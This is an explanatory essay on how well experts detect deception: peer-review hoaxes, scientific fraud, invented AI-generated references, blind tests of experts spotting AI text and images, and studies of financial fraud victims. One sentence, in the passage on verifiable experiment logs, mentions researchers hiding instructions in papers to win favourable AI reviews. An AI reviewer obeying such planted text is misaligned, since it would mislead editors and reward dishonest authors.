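John Bohannon, a journalist with a doctorate in biology, ran a much larger test for Science magazine in 2013. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, he reports sending versions of a fake cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, most of which charge authors for publication. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its first graph showed the same effect at every dose. The chemical had been dissolved in alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison cells had received no alcohol. Bohannon thought any competent reviewer would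 see these flaws easily.

Of the journals that received the paper, 157 accepted it, 98 rejected it, and 49 had either shut down or not yet decided. Most of the failures had little to do with experts' judgement, because about 60% of the decisions came with no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that did review the paper, 70% accepted it, usually after comments on layout and language. Reviewers at only 36 journals pointed out any scientific problem, and editors at 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

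Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) objected that Bohannon had no control group, and he agreed. He had considered testing subscription journals, but they took too long to reply, and he said he wasn't claiming either type was better. He also sent no sound papers, so the rejections don't show that the journals that rejected the fakes could tell good work from bad.

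Publishers on a well-known blacklist accepted the paper 82% of the time, compared with 45% for those in a respected directory. PLOS ONE, which critics had accused of low standards, asked about the ethics of the animal work and then rejected the paper on scientific grounds.

### Sokal and the "grievance studies" papers

The physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax is more famous than either of these tests, but it provides less evidence about reviewers because the journal that published his article, Social Text, did not use outside reviewers at the time. The article argued that quantum gravity supported fashionable ideas in cultural theory, and Sokal filled it with scientific nonsense. The journal's editors were scholars of culture and literature, and no physicist checked the physics. The editors later said they had found the article awkward and asked for cuts, which Sokal refused, but had taken it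 as a sincere effort by a scientist. The hoax shows that people may defer to an expert from another field, especially one who agrees with them.

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian tried something similar on journals that did use peer review. They wrote 20 fake papers, mostly for journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". When a newspaper reporter's questions forced them to stop in October 2018, journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of those. Seven more were still under consideration, and the hoaxers had given up on the other six.

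One published paper was supposedly based on inspecting the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon. Another accepted paper reworked part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in feminist language. Defenders of the project said it showed that these fields would accept absurd or cruel conclusions if the politics were right. Critics replied that the hoaxers had sent nothing to journals in other fields, so they could not show that these fields were unusually gullible. One reviewer, David Schieber, complained that the hoaxers had quoted his encouraging remarks about a paper he had recommended rejecting.

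The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz reanalysed the project in 2021. He found that papers were more likely to be accepted if they claimed to be based on empirical data, and less likely at journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal). These patterns are tentative because there were only 20 papers, but the first suggests that inventing data got papers past reviewers more reliably than arguing for something absurd. Lagerspetz also noted that the hoaxers had improved their papers by following reviewers' advice, until some were hard to distinguish from sincere work.

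### Frauds that reviewers passed

Scientists who fabricate results to advance their careers have more to gain than hoaxers and don't plan to confess. The case histories below show how reviewers can miss fraud, but not how often they do.

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of apparent breakthroughs around 2000, including transistors made from a single layer of organic molecules. Science and Nature published many of them. In 2002 Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical noise, the random fluctuations that should never repeat. An investigating committee found that he had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined.

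The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented whole experiments. He would design a study with a student or colleague, claim to have run it at a school, and hand over a finished data set. His fraud deceived co-authors and reviewers for years. Three young researchers at Tilburg University became suspicious because his data looked implausible, collected evidence for months and reported him in 2011. The committees that investigated found fraud in 55 publications. They also criticised reviewers and editors for encouraging neat, appealing stories, which are easiest to produce when the data are invented.

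In May 2020 The Lancet published a study that claimed to link the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid patients. A small American company called Surgisphere had provided the data, supposedly the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization suspended part of a drug trial because of the study. Within days, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter listing problems, and journalists at the Guardian found that the study reported more Covid deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data. The Lancet retracted the paper in June, and the New England Journal of Medicine retracted another that relied on the same company.

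Experts raised concerns in all three cases, although journalists also helped with Surgisphere. Their knowledge protected science, but only after someone became suspicious and looked beyond a single manuscript. Sohn and McEuen compared several papers, Stapel's accusers had access to his data sets, and the Guardian had official death counts. This fits Levine's theory that people believe by default until something triggers doubt.

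### Paper mills and invented references

Companies called paper mills also commit fraud by producing papers and selling places on the list of authors. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 titles and topics that sellers had advertised on social media and looked for them in the conference proceedings of IEEE, an engineering society. Pirelli found 2,062 matching papers at 366 conferences. At the conference with the highest share, they made up 23.5% of all papers.

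Pirelli identified these papers mainly through the advertisements, which reviewers would not have seen. A purchased paper may be competent work with only its authorship false, and reviewers have little chance of detecting that from the text. The count also does not show how many purchased papers reviewers rejected.

AI models often make up plausible references, and some authors copy them into papers without checking. These references should be much easier to catch, because anyone can search for a title, even if they can't recognise AI-written prose.

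Many flawed papers still get past reviewers, even when the reviewers are AI researchers. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked most of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that three to five reviewers had read each paper. One reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", but others were more deceptive, such as one that linked to a real paper by different authors. The NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag such references in 2025 (quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research*, 2026).

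The table shows the share of papers in several audits that had at least one invented reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three conferences on language technology. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education, including the conference SIGCSE TS. The biomedical figures come from an audit in The Lancet that Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

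| Published or accepted papers | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Language technology conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| SIGCSE TS, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |

The audits used different methods, so the rise within a field is more informative than the differences between fields. People also checked the references that software had flagged, which is essential because such software often flags real references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that 78.5% of the "phantom" references flagged in a set of AI survey papers were real ones that the software had garbled, and only 5.1% were entirely invented. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools, and the one that caught the most bad references (32 of 33)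 also wrongly flagged 36 of 71 good ones.

None of these audits shows what proportion of invented references reviewers catch, because the audits don't count the papers that reviewers stopped. According to the ACL 2026 conference's statement on hallucinated references, its reviewers identified many, and the organisers rejected those submissions. A final check then found invented references in more than 100 other papers that had already been accepted, and the organisers rejected those too.

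Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, came closer to measuring how many invented references survive. They traced 2,241 biology manuscripts from a public archive to their published versions in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may still understate how many reviewers catch, since it leaves out manuscripts that were never published.

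Reviewers most likely miss fake references because they don't check them. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 30 reviewers, and 76.7% said they did not thoroughly check references. The survey was small, but the result is plausible. A typical paper in Sakai's sample had 39 references, and most reviewers would rather spend their time on the argument than search for every one.

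### Faulty arguments and false data

Reviewers seem to be best at finding mistakes in reasoning or method that are visible in the manuscript and familiar from their own field, such as biased randomisation or the missing comparison group that some of Bohannon's reviewers noticed. The studies with planted errors show that reviewers are far from perfect even at this.

False data in a familiar form are much harder to detect. A fabricator who knows the field can report the usual statistics and roughly the results everyone expected. When Bohannon was preparing his fake paper, his scientific advisers warned him that the data in early drafts were so strange that they looked interesting, as though he might have discovered something. He made them duller. Practice won't necessarily help reviewers, because they seldom get the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition needs.

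*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) identifies 20 submissions to the AI conference ICLR 2027 with unfinished or placeholder content. Some included statements that the results were simulated or predicted and had to be replaced with real measurements. Shah cautions that this doesn't prove anyone meant to deceive or that AI was involved. But if the authors had deleted those statements and left the numbers, a reviewer would have had far less reason to doubt the numbers.

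More careful reading would not help much with that, but asking for records might. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that machine learning researchers submit the logs and results of their main experiments with their papers, and that reviewers formally rate whether these match the paper. An AI reviewer would not be a substitute, since it would see the same manuscript, and some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to win favourable AI reviews. A determined fraudster could fake the logs too, but that would take more work than inventing a table and would give investigators more material in which to find a repeated pattern like the one that exposed Schön.

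## Blind tests of whether experts recognise AI-generated work

In a blind test, researchers mix AI-generated items with human ones, remove the labels and ask experts which are which. When half the items come from AI, someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. Peer review doesn't usually test whether reviewers can recognise AI-generated work, because editors ask them to judge whether a paper is good rather than who wrote it.

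Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people tend to miss fakes or to call real images fake. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists judged 200 images, half real and half made by an older kind of image generator. The first caught 91% of the fakes but called 49% of the real images fake. The second caught 54% of the fakes and called 30% of the real images fake. Their scores on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, are about 1.37 and 0.62, so the first was better at distinguishing the images but also much more inclined to call any image fake. Both dermatologists co-authored the study, so they may not be typical.

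Experts' scores against older generators are also a poor guide to how well they would do against current ones. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the images from CycleGAN, an older generator, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from newer diffusion models for real images or altered versions of real ones.

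### Scientific abstracts and papers

In 2023, the eight experts in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* correctly told ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the format.

Newer models' writing is harder to identify. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists then judged all 60 abstracts, including the 15 originals. They correctly identified 49% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 38% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, where 0 is chance. They judged 60% of Claude's abstracts to be human-written, compared with 62% of the abstracts that humans wrote. GPT-5.5's abstracts were easier to identify, possibly because they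 contained about twice as many numbers as the others.

The urologists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and they agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Seven of the eight were still in training, so the test can't show whether senior urologists would do better. It also had no lay group for comparison.

Hack's team also describes a similar test in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), in which 20 clinicians were right 44.7% of the time. They mistook human abstracts for AI more often than the reverse, so the direction of the bias can vary even among doctors doing nearly the same task.

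Results were similar for other medical texts. In *The detectability paradox* (2026), experts were right 58% to 61% of the time when they judged whether medical reports were AI-generated. Some of the reports were written by AI models with downloadable weights.

Whole papers give reviewers more evidence to judge by. In Hack, Attal and colleagues' *Blinded by the Bot*, reviewers of otolaryngology review articles mistook only 7% of the human manuscripts for AI-generated ones. They caught 86% of the manuscripts by Gemini 2.0, which had invented many of its references, but only half of those by GPT-4. Reviewers did worse in a test reported by ENTtoday (2025), in which most failed to recognise a manuscript written entirely by GPT-4o.

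In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers by its AI system to a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops are less selective than the main conference. The reviewers' job was to assess the papers, so the result is better evidence about the quality of the work than about whether experts can recognise AI-generated papers.

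### Medical images

Radiologists are better at telling fake X-rays from real ones once they know that some are fake. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists with 264 images, half of them real. The fakes came from GPT-4o and from RoentGen, a model that makes chest X-rays. The radiologists first thought they were rating the images' technical quality, and only seven noticed anything artificial. Once told about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified about 75% of the images in the GPT-4o set and, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), 70% in the RoentGen set. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

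In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Their four radiologists, who had between 4 and 20 years of experience, caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images. This gives a d′ of 1.3, which means they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart, but they were very reluctant to call an image fake. With the same ability and no bias towards either answer, they would have got about 74% of each kind right. Nobody had told them that four-fifths of the images were fake.

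Radiologists caught 34% of the fake X-rays that were generated from a real X-ray of a healthy person, compared with 56% of those generated from a written description alone.

One small study seems to show that expertise makes people easier to fool. In *When expertise fails* (2026), Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues showed 31 dermatologists one ChatGPT-5 image of a man with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, and three real photographs. Eight of the nine trainees caught the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced doctors did, and all three leading vitiligo specialists missed it.

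Those three specialists had an overall accuracy of 25%, which means they called two-thirds of the real photographs fake, so being too trusting can't alone explain their errors. The test had one fake and three real images, so a few odd features could have produced this result. The trainees were also younger and may have seen more AI images.

Once they knew which image was fake, all three specialists pointed out that the man's hair was still dark where his skin had lost its colour, which is unusual in vitiligo. None of the trainees mentioned this. The specialists had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it to question whether the image was real, much as Stanovich's account would predict.

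### Art, poetry and fiction

Artists are better than other people at recognising AI images, at least older ones. In 2024, Anna Ha, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested people on human artworks and images from generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3. About 180 online workers were right 59% of the time, while more than 4,000 professional artists were right 75% of the time. A group of 13 artists who had practice at spotting AI images reached 83%. Knowledge of art seems to have helped, and practice with AI images may have helped further.

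*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a test in which ordinary readers tried to tell AI poems from human ones. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Experts can prefer human writing to AI imitations when lay readers don't, but further training can make experts prefer the AI's work too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing and three AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges chose between the human and AI versions. When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the models were trained further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Lay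 judges preferred the AI version in both cases.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 trained readers with 516 other college-educated readers. The trained readers agreed with each other moderately well about quality, while the others hardly agreed at all. Training had probably given the first group a shared standard, so their dislike of the earlier AI writing wasn't just snobbery.

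Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that learning of their preference for AI writing shook the expert writers' confidence in their taste. This suggests that they hadn't recognised the writing as AI-generated. The preference alone wouldn't show this, because someone could knowingly prefer the AI version.

### Student essays

Reading student writing all the time doesn't seem to make teachers good at recognising AI essays. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews blind tests, including one from 2025 in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

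*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of new and experienced teachers. The new teachers couldn't tell AI essays from those of students learning English. The experienced ones did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they didn't realise that AI can write badly on request. Both groups were overconfident.

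### People who write with AI

The people who have best recognised recent AI-generated text had a different kind of expertise, gained by often using AI for writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first asked five freelancers to judge 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, judged almost all the articles correctly.

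Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth participant. They recruited ten editors and writers who often used AI and gave them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. These four and the original editor became the expert panel.

The panel judged four more sets of 60 articles, without feedback on its answers. The articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with every sentence reworded, from OpenAI's o1-pro, and from o1-pro with instructions to avoid the signs the panel had said it looked for. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote was wrong only once.

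The panel knew which words AI overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed when all the quotations sounded alike. The four freelancers without this experience looked for the wrong things. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people.

The table compares the panel with other groups. The tests used different material, so small differences in d′ mean little.

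| Judges | AI-generated items | AI items caught | Human or real items wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues' panel | Articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 2.8 |
| The same panel | Articles by o1-pro, told to avoid the usual signs | 74% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Otolaryngology reviewers | Review articles by GPT-4 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Radiologists (Wang and colleagues) | Chest X-rays by two 2026 generators | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
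| German lecturers | Academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Urologists | Abstracts by three 2026 models | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Freelancers who rarely wrote with AI | Articles by GPT-4o | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |

Not everyone who writes with AI can recognise AI-generated articles as the panel did, since six of the ten recruits failed the screening. The near-perfect record also came from the panel's vote, and individual members could do badly. One member caught 93% of the reworded GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none of the o1-pro articles written to avoid detection. This person had treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro's articles contained plenty of both.

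It is unclear whether the panel could still do this with the models of late 2026. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that new versions of a model often lose the surface signs of earlier ones, so people who rely on particular words will have to keep learning new ones. Differences in storytelling may last longer. The AI stories in that study had tidier plots and stated their themes more openly, and software using only such features separated them from human stories with a score of about 93%.

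AI-generated text still contains recognisable signs of its origin. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best detectors caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents and flagged almost no human-written ones. The study didn't test people, who may not be able to learn the same signs.

### Experience of the generator or knowledge of the subject

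These results suggest that seeing a lot of a generator's output, and knowing that it is AI-generated, helps more than knowing the subject. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where the text came from, which comes close to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. A urologist reading abstracts never finds out which ones AI wrote. Skill with language alone can't explain the panel's success, because the four freelancers who did badly included a writer and an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter.

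In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models distinguished AI text from human text correctly 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages. On Chinese student essays they reached 97% to 98%, far above the German lecturers. But most of the tests showed a human text and an AI text side by side, which is easier than judging one at a time, and many used a single judge. Despite their experience, the judges did no better than chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles.

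A randomised experiment by Milička's team found that feedback improves detection. The team gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair written by a human and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Those without feedback did worst when they felt most certain, when they were wrong more often than right, but feedback largely corrected this.

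There is also evidence against this explanation. In Milička's experiment, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy, with or without feedback. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that familiarity with AI didn't help the 17 radiologists either. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Accuracy was about 59% and barely improved as people went on.

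Some of this conflict may come from how researchers measure experience. A person who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day counts as a frequent user but has little reason to study its prose, and using a chatbot gives a radiologist no practice with fake X-rays. Experience is more likely to help when people learn from labelled examples of the same kind of work by a similar generator. Even then, brief training may not be enough. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment with GPT-3 in which brief training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

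Subject knowledge and general ability still seem to matter somewhat. Bone specialists did better than other radiologists, and artists did better than online workers. Milička and colleagues also cite one study in which fluid intelligence predicted how well people detected AI text and another in which cognitive reflection affected accuracy.

### When a failure to recognise AI work does harm

Hack's team gave the models real studies and told them not to invent anything. A urologist who mistakes one of Claude's abstracts for a human's is wrong about who wrote it, but has still learned something true about the medicine if the abstract is accurate.

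Other AI work is harmful because its content is false. The 17 radiologists diagnosed the fake X-rays as accurately as the real ones, at about 92%, but a fake X-ray can show a fracture that no patient has, and someone could use the diagnosis to support an insurance claim. Invented references and made-up results mislead readers whether a person or an AI wrote them, as happened when reviewers passed fabricated research by humans. Recognising AI authorship would help only by prompting readers to check the content.

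Authorship matters in student essays because the teacher wants to know what the student can do. But teachers who are poor at detecting AI can do more harm by acting on their suspicions than by missing AI-written essays. If 10 out of 100 essays came from AI, lecturers as accurate as the 63 tested in Germany would catch about six of them and wrongly suspect about 32 honest students.

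## Who loses money to fraud: surveys, staged scams and cognitive decline

Researchers are almost never present when fraud victims lose their savings, so most of what they know comes from surveys and lists of known victims, both of which miss many people. *Nearly 8 Out of 10 People Warned by the FBI* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the people the FBI warned about an investment scam had no idea they were victims. They were happy with their apparent gains, but the money was already gone.

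### Victims who did well on a finance quiz

The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) is an early source of the contrast between investment and lottery victims that Kieffer and Mottola later described. The group worked for the educational foundation of NASD, the body that then oversaw American stockbrokers. It telephoned 165 people who had lost at least $1,000 to fraud and 150 randomly selected non-victims over 45. About 70 of the victims had lost money in fake investments and the rest in fake lotteries.

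The researchers gave everyone eight questions about finance and expected victims to do worse than non-victims. Lottery victims did worse, but investment victims did better. The last column of the table covers 73 non-victims who were likely to be active investors, because they met at least two of five criteria, such as having a college degree or consulting a stockbroker.

| Correct answers | Investment victims | Lottery victims | All non-victims | Likely investors among the non-victims |
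|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight questions | 58% | 32% | 41% | 48% |
| Mutual funds don't guarantee a return | 73% | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| Bond prices fall when interest rates rise | 54% | 6% | 27% | 36% |
| Diversification reduces risk | 34% | 10% | 29% | 38% |

Investment victims were also better educated. About 69% had a college degree, compared with 37% of non-victims and 24% of lottery victims.

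The report's text puts the quiz gap between investment victims and non-victims at almost 27 percentage points, but its table gives about 17. The gap between the victims and the likely investors was about 9 points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Victims also did no better than the likely investors on diversification, which may be the most useful of these ideas against fraud, since people who spread their savings widely can lose only part of them to one swindler.

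These results don't show that financial knowledge makes people easier to deceive. Investment swindlers gain little from people with no money to invest, so they probably pitched to the victims more often than to the non-victims. Some victims may also have learned about bonds and mutual funds after losing their money. Later learning can't explain their degrees, though, since most people over 45 finished studying long ago.

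The samples are also a problem. The victims came from lists that a fraud-prevention call centre had obtained through law enforcement, so people whose losses never reached the authorities were unlikely to be included. About 78% of the non-victims called refused to take part, compared with 50% of the investment victims. The researchers took this as a sign that victims are more willing to talk to strangers on the phone, but victims may simply have been more interested in a survey about fraud.

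The researchers offered three explanations for the quiz results. The first was that people may fail to use what they know, much as Stanovich would expect. The second was the "expert snare", in which a swindler praises the target's expertise and the target then avoids asking basic questions for fear of looking ignorant. The third, which the researchers favoured, was that knowing how bonds work does not help people recognise a persuasion tactic.

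The survey supports the expert snare a little. Investment victims were more likely than the likely investors to say they relied on their own experience and knowledge when investing. In later research on people who had reported scams, the FINRA Foundation lists several attitudes that may matter, including the belief that asking too many questions can make a person seem ignorant. But investment victims were also more likely to attend free investment seminars, where they would have met more salespeople, both honest and dishonest. The survey can't show whether they lost money because they trusted their own judgement or because they heard more pitches.

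### Different pitches for different people

The same group studied recordings of phone swindlers. American law enforcement agencies had taken over the phone lines of elderly people who were getting many fraudulent calls, and investigators had posed as the victims when they answered. In 128 of these calls, the researchers counted 1,103 uses of 13 persuasion tactics, or 8.6 per call. The most common were the promise of wealth (248 uses), the claim that an offer was scarce (168) and the claim to represent a reputable business (121).

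Swindlers adapted their pitch to the scam and the target. Lottery callers asked few questions and talked mostly about the prize. Investment callers held long conversations, often several, and asked a lot about the target's personal life. They relied heavily on the firm's supposed reputation and on stories about people who had already invested. One swindler told the researchers that he began each call to a religious victim by praying with her for 15 minutes.

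This makes it hard to learn about ability from the losses of real victims. Everyone in a persuasion experiment gets the same message, but a swindler may use a more sophisticated pitch on a retired accountant than on a retired cleaner. The two may then lose money equally often, even though the accountant would have seen through the cleaner's pitch.

The recordings are also limited because they came from the phone lines of people who had already fallen for a scam, and they don't show which tactics worked. The researchers also found nearly all the main tactics on television shopping channels, where a clock counts down the time left to buy a bracelet and a caller praises hers. Recognising a tactic is therefore not enough to identify a fraud, which is also a problem for the inoculation videos that teach people to name manipulation techniques.

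### Surveys disagree about education

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, has since replaced NASD, and its foundation has paid for much of the American research on fraud victims. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues surveyed 1,004 adults chosen to represent the American public for the foundation (*Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, 2026). About 14% said they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year. The figure was 22% for people who hadn't finished high school and 11% for college graduates. It was 19% for people with incomes below $50,000 and 10% for those earning $100,000 or more.

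The groups that lost money more often were less likely to say they had received a suspicious message. Less educated people may encounter fewer fraud attempts and fall for more of them, or they may encounter just as many and not notice, since the survey covered only messages people had suspected were fraudulent. The 22% figure is also imprecise, because a sample of this size would include few people who left school without a diploma.

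However, Xiao, Mascio and colleagues cite an analysis of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, in which better-educated and wealthier people were more likely to report having been defrauded in the past five years.

The two surveys may have picked up different frauds, and also differences in who admits to a loss. When the Consumer Fraud Research Group asked its verified victims whether anyone had defrauded them, between 20% and 60% said yes, depending on how the question was worded.

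Suppose that 10% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates are victims, but 60% of the graduate victims admit it and only 30% of the others do. In a survey, 6% of graduates and 3% of non-graduates would report losing money, and readers would conclude that graduates were twice as vulnerable. If graduates were more embarrassed than non-graduates and so admitted it less often, they would seem less vulnerable, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

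A 2026 study at the Indian university IIT Madras found that victims of financial cybercrime were often highly educated. Senjo reports in *Can top professionals fall for cyber fraud?* (2026) that they included doctors, bankers, IT workers and people with cybersecurity certificates, and that swindlers often reached them during a period of stress or upheaval. Lists of such victims show that digital skill doesn't make people immune to fraud, but not whether it reduces the risk.

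### Knowledge and the risk-free 25% offer

Researchers can ask people to judge a fraudulent offer instead of relying on them to admit they were defrauded. The FINRA Foundation asks survey respondents whether they would invest in something that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. No honest firm can promise that return, which would turn $10,000 into about $30,500.

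In Fontes's survey, 63% of respondents said they would definitely or probably invest. The survey asked this first, before mentioning fraud, so nothing had put them on their guard. Investors were more likely to accept than non-investors (72% versus 52%), as were people earning more than $100,000 compared with those earning less than $50,000 (74% versus 58%). Yet the high earners had lost money to fraud about half as often as the lower earners.

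The question probably measures more than gullibility. Someone with no savings may say no because they have nothing to invest. Others may treat the offer as hypothetical and take "guaranteed" as true, which would make accepting it sensible. The survey also had no honest offer for comparison, so people who refuse all investments would get a perfect score for spotting fraud.

Advanced financial knowledge does seem to help with this question. *Most investors lack advanced risk knowledge, FINRA finds* (Randall, 2026) describes an analysis that divided 2,861 American investors into three groups based on their answers to 13 questions about investing. Of those with low knowledge, 49% would take the 25% offer, compared with 54% of those with basic knowledge and 35% of those with advanced knowledge. The 5-point difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, since only about 460 people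 had low knowledge, but the advanced group clearly did better.

If the middle group really did worst, this would resemble McGuire's prediction that people of middling ability are the easiest to persuade with a fairly complicated message. A simpler explanation is that the advanced group understood risk. Most of the questions that set this group apart were on that subject, such as what happens to people who invest with borrowed money. Someone who has learned that high returns come with high risk has a direct reason to distrust a risk-free 25%, which more basic knowledge, such as what a bond is, doesn't provide.

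Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip reported a similar result in 2020. People whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to detect fraud, while good habits in everyday money management made almost no difference. The effect of knowledge is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the NASD quiz result.

Basic knowledge may help with other kinds of scam. In a study by the FINRA Foundation and the research organisation RAND, 1,509 adults listed the methods they thought swindlers used. *Advisors face an awareness gap* (Randall, 2026) reports that people who did better on a three-question finance quiz were more likely to mention threats, impostors, identity theft and fake goods, but no more likely to mention offers of quick money or prizes. College graduates were less likely to mention threats than people with only a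 high-school diploma, and people who mentioned threats were less likely to have lost money to a scam.

Naming a scam in a survey is easier than recognising one on the phone, but the result suggests one reason why financially literate people still lose money to investment fraud. The warning sign is a high return, which is what investors are looking for.

### Overconfidence

Confidence may matter as well as knowledge. In December 2026 the FINRA Foundation published a new analysis of the same survey of 2,861 investors. The researchers counted people as overconfident if they rated their own investment knowledge above the average rating but scored below average on a 12-question quiz. A quarter of the sample met this description. According to *Overconfident investors are more likely to fall for scams, FINRA study finds* (Randall, 2026), 8% of the overconfident investors had lost money to an investment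 scam, compared with 1% to 3% in the other groups. The overconfident investors were also more likely to accept the 25% offer (58%, compared with 45% to 49%).

Overconfident investors made up a quarter of the sample but about three-fifths of the victims. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, education and income. Investors who knew little and rated their knowledge as low hardly ever reported a loss, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result.

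Exposure might explain some of it. About 39% of the overconfident group traded options, compared with 22% of all the investors, and people who trade risky products probably hear more pitches, both honest and dishonest.

Careless answers could also explain the difference. Someone who agrees with everything in a survey will rate their knowledge highly, fail the quiz, accept the 25% offer and report having lost money to a scam. They would also report plenty of sensible behaviour, and the overconfident group did report more of it, including checking their adviser's record. Half of that group said they worried about investment fraud, compared with 37% of the whole sample. Genuine overconfidence doesn't obviously lead people to worry more and check more. Only about 100 people in the sample reported a loss, so a few dozen careless respondents could have produced most of the difference.

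In an earlier study, *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age?* (2020), Samanez-Larkin, Mottola and colleagues tested more than 1,200 people aged 58 to 101 in and around Chicago. They measured overconfidence by subtracting each person's financial literacy score from their confidence in their financial knowledge. Overconfident people were more willing to take financial risks, but they were not consistently more susceptible to scams or more likely to have been victims.

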